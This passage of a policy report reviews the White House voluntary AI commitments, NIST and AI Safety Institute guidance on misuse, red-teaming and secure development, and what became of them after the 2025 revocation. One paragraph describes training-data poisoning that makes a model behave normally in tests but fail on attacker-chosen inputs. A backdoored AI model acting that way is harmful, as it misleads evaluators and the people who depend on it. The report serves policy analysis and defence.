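Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, and they make three recommendations for future ones. Governments should state precise goals and the evidence that would show a company had met them. They should also fit commitments to each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that builds few models to secure model weights. Companies should report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing, including whether they changed their practices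 as a result. The White House had already done some of this in September 2024, when it obtained separate commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent. Meta and Microsoft, for instance, accepted different obligations that reflected their services.

### The commitments after 2024

The commitments were promises by companies and did not depend on the order, so they "were not undone", as Wang and colleagues wrote, when Trump revoked it in January 2025. But no office was responsible for monitoring them, so whether they still matter depends largely on the companies. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that lists its various commitments and what it has done about each. They named seven other signatories that had published or discussed how they were meeting the White House commitments, and Apple was not among them. The researchers also disputed some of those companies'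 claims. Meta, for example, counted its public documents as information sharing, but the researchers required sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

Apple later published more about its models in a July 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). The company wrote that internal and external evaluators had tested both the models and each feature for safety before deployment, and that it had red-teamed for risks specific to particular regions. The report also describes appropriate use more clearly, stating that the on-device model suits tasks such as summarising text and "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". The researchers did not score this report, but that description might have earned Apple a point.

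Apple disclosed less about test results, however, than it had a year earlier. The 2025 report describes the safety evaluations and red-teaming but gives no results from either, whereas the 2024 report included violation rates. Whether this broke the pledge depends on which text Apple signed. Apple's own evaluation placed the new server model behind GPT-4o, so the July text would not cover that model. The September text probably would, since Apple described its new models as more capable than before. If Apple signed the September text and it applies, Apple had committed to publishing the adversarial testing results that the 2025 report omits.

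## The NIST and AI Safety Institute guidance, and what remained after the order was revoked

The voluntary commitments left each company to decide how to test its own models. On the day the White House announced Apple's signature, NIST released five products, one of which gave much more detailed advice on testing. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* lists three final documents: a guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1), a guide to secure software development (SP 800-218A) and a plan for international standards (AI 100-5). The two new products were the Dioptra software package for testing models and the AI Safety Institute's first draft of guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1). The Department of Commerce described the misuse guidelines as voluntary, and the final documents did not bind companies either.

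### The draft guidelines on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) covers only deliberate harm, such as using a model to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or generate sexual images of children. It leaves bias and false answers to other NIST guidance. Most of the advice is for the company that first develops a model, because that company has the most control over the model's capabilities, its safeguards and who gets access to it.

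The draft has seven objectives:

1. **Anticipate misuse.** Before building a model, list who might misuse it and how, and estimate its dangerous capabilities from those of similar models.
2. **Plan.** Decide what level of risk is unacceptable, and how to stay below it.
3. **Manage the risk of theft.** Adjust or halt development if the chance that someone will steal the model makes the risk too high.
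4. **Measure the risk.** Test the model's capabilities, and use red teams to attack its safeguards.
5. **Manage the risk before deployment.** Offer the model to users, or release its weights, only if the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Respond to misuse after deployment.** Monitor for it, plan for incidents, and protect employees and outside researchers who report problems.
7. **Be open about the risk.** Publish regular reports on test results and safeguards.

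Under each objective, the institute suggested practices, recommended ways to carry them out, and listed documents that could show what a company had done. One practice under the fourth objective is to use red teams to test whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. Before a company concludes that attackers are unlikely to succeed, it should check that a well-resourced red team has failed under realistic conditions. The team should consist of independent outside experts with a goal set in advance. If real attackers would have more time or expertise than the team, the company should allow for this when it interprets the result, or make the team's task easier. The company should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to possession of the model's weights.

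The matching documents describe the team's goal, members, expertise, resources and timetable, the strategies it tried, and its results at each level of access. Readers need these details because a failed attack means little if the team had two days and no relevant expertise. But the institute let companies choose to share the documents only with selected parties, so the public might never see them.

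Under the second objective, each company sets its own limit on risk, and the institute told companies to weigh a model's benefits when setting it. Two companies could therefore follow the guidelines fully and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

### The other four products

The Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) is a companion to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks. It describes 12 risks and just over 200 actions that developers can take against them. One risk is confabulation, often called hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. The suggested actions include checking the sources and citations in a system's answers, before release and during use, and not judging its abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. The profile sets no maximum error rate, so developers must decide when a system is accurate enough.

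SP 800-218A extends an existing NIST framework for writing secure software. Ordinary software security concentrates on the code, but an attacker can also compromise an AI model by "poisoning" its training data. NIST's example is data that leads a model to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The guide recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. It is best to do this before training, because a poisoned model may behave normally in most tests and fail only on inputs the attacker chose.

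Dioptra measures how much an attack degrades a model. If a model correctly identifies 95 of 100 road signs before an attack but only 60 after it, its accuracy falls by 35 percentage points, and the user can compare this figure with the damage from other attacks. The software is free, and NIST suggested that government agencies and smaller businesses could use it to check developers' claims. NIST presented Dioptra as a response to the order's requirement to help with model testing, so there was at least one finished product for that part of the red-teaming requirement.

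The standards plan (AI 100-5) is for American companies, researchers and officials who work on AI standards with people in other countries. It aims to promote standards reached by consensus, and it suggests that people from a wider range of disciplines and countries help write them.

### What outsiders said about the misuse draft

Comments on the misuse draft were due on 9 September 2024. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, responded for the industry in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). SIIA wanted the institute to admit how little anyone could yet measure, and to label practices "aspirational" where it could offer no technical guidance. It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

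The draft gives some support to SIIA's first point. The institute told companies to get "reliable evidence" that safeguards work before relying on them, but acknowledged that effective techniques for evaluating safeguards were lacking. It called the draft's seven objectives aspirational, but not the practices under them. Calling the practices aspirational too would have been more accurate, but it might have given companies an excuse to skip the hardest steps.

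Other commenters wanted the institute's guidance to be broader. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended that the objectives cover a model's whole life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) praised the draft but asked for a way to report incidents of misuse. It also asked for advice on systems of several AI agents, in which misuse of one could spread to the others.

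The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, objected to the focus on initial developers. It wanted the guidelines to cover everyone who handles a model and to deal more clearly with open-weight models. Developers of those models cannot monitor or cut off people who run them on their own computers. The draft advised these developers to consider other ways of detecting misuse, but did not name any. However, only the initial developer can decide whether to release the weights, and it cannot take them back afterwards. This is a good reason to give initial developers the most attention, though not to leave everyone else out.

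### The second draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. More than 70 experts had commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft has new appendices on measuring risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

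Several changes match what commenters had asked for. A new section lists suggested steps for eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores and users. The institute reworded the objective on theft as "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)", which makes more sense for developers who give their weights away. The AI Alliance wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and these two changes are consistent with that, although others may have asked for them too. In a new footnote, the institute accepts that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully, which partly matches SIIA's position. The institute kept the order of the seven objectives but added a diagram relating them to a model's life cycle, a smaller change than IAPS had wanted.

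The second draft also states more clearly that the guidelines concern "marginal risk", the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. A model that only repeats instructions already found in textbooks would add little risk. Focusing on marginal risk stops developers from attributing to a model dangers that would exist without it, but the result depends on what the model is compared with. If each company compares its new model with its competitors' latest models, every release may appear to add little risk even as the total risk grows.

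NIST was still inviting comments on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, with a deadline of 15 March. No final version appears to have followed. The institute's successor published other documents in the same series. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reported a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, in early 2026, and NIST has also published AI 800-4, on AI systems after deployment. The misuse guidelines still had some official support when Trump revoked the order, because the National Security Memorandum also required the institute to issue such guidance.

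### The arguments over revocation

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous and an obstacle to innovation. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office and gave a fuller justification three days later in Executive Order 14179. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) describes existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

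Trump's new order did not name a specific barrier. The argument that Executive Order 14110 created barriers is most plausible for the reporting duty on developers of the largest models, which took staff time and required companies to give the government sensitive information. It is weaker for NIST's guidance, which companies were free to ignore.

But voluntary guidance can later acquire legal force. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a possible defence if they discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply with the Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. A company could reasonably see this as pressure to follow the profile, or as welcome protection from lawsuits.

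The main argument against revocation is that the government gave up an instruction to collect information about the most dangerous models before anyone had shown that the reports slowed innovation. There is also some evidence that the order had not held back AI within the government. MeriTalk reported that federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, compared with 757 a year earlier. But part of the increase may be due to better counting, since GAO had found in December 2023 that some agencies' lists were incomplete or inaccurate. The figures also don't cover private companies, which were the main concern of the order's critics.

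### What survived the review

Revoking the order did not automatically cancel what agencies had already produced. Executive Order 14179 directed three senior White House officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct "America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. The new order did not require the officials to publish their findings, so outsiders have to work out what happened to each product.

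| Product | What happened after January 2025 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) | Apparently still a second draft | Mid-2026 |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | Kept, apparently unchanged | Early 2026 |
| SP 800-218A, Dioptra and AI 100-5 | NIST still listed all three | February 2025 |
| Commerce's advice not to restrict open-weight models | New administration also encouraged such models | July 2025 |
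| National Security Memorandum | Placed under a separate review | January 2025 |
| Research computing pilot | Kept, with plans for a lasting service | July 2025 |
| AI hiring programme | Lost its basis in the order; a different programme followed | December 2025 |
| Budget office policies on AI | Replaced | April 2025 |

The evidence for the third row is limited. NIST's July 2024 announcement still described the products after NIST updated it on 6 February 2025, which shows only that NIST had not withdrawn them by then.

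NIST's AI work was fairly well protected from the revocation because much of it did not depend on Biden's order. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* marks the order as rescinded, but also lists laws that direct NIST to develop AI standards, testbeds and a framework for managing risk. Trump could not end these duties by executive order, though he could change how NIST carried them out.

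The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan did not name the Generative AI Profile, but the profile's 12 risks include misinformation and harmful bias, so a consistent revision would probably affect it too. An unofficial online tracker, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, had found no revised draft by April 2026, and its companion page, *NIST AI 600-1*, described the profile as unchanged early that year. Both are weaker sources than a statement from NIST. NIST updated its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, and the page still lists the framework and a proposal to adapt it for critical infrastructure.

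NIST also continued to work on attacks against AI systems, the subject of Dioptra and of part of SP 800-218A. In a bulletin of 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) invited comments on a new draft that classifies such attacks and the defences against them. The draft focuses on AI agents, which the Generative AI Profile does not cover in detail.

The National Security Memorandum was a separate directive, so it did not lapse with the order. But when Trump revoked the order, he also told the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. The adviser did not have to publish the recommendations, and the memorandum's later status is uncertain.

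The research computing pilot had support in both administrations. Congress had asked for a study of such a resource in a 2020 law, and the Action Plan called for a lasting organisation to run it. The hiring programme was more vulnerable. Trump froze most federal civilian hiring on the day he revoked the order, and in December 2025 the administration launched its own scheme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists.

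Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise Biden's policies on how agencies use and buy AI. According to GAO, the office issued the replacements in April, so they were at least a week late. The new policy on use kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, and agencies still had to appoint a chief AI officer and list their uses of AI each year. The largest changes were therefore to the duties on private developers and to the government's testing body.

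### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its work also changed. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Security remained on the list, but preventing the misuse of American models was no longer a separate item. The centre continued to test models, and its publications that year included evaluations of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

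*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By 12 October the centre's name had changed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That day, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

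*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, described a weakened centre that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that politicians or the technology industry could influence the centre's findings, while others thought that closer ties to the president might bring it more money and attention. Outsiders have little way to tell which side is right without published results.

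Federal testing of new models is currently voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers may give the government access to models before release. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
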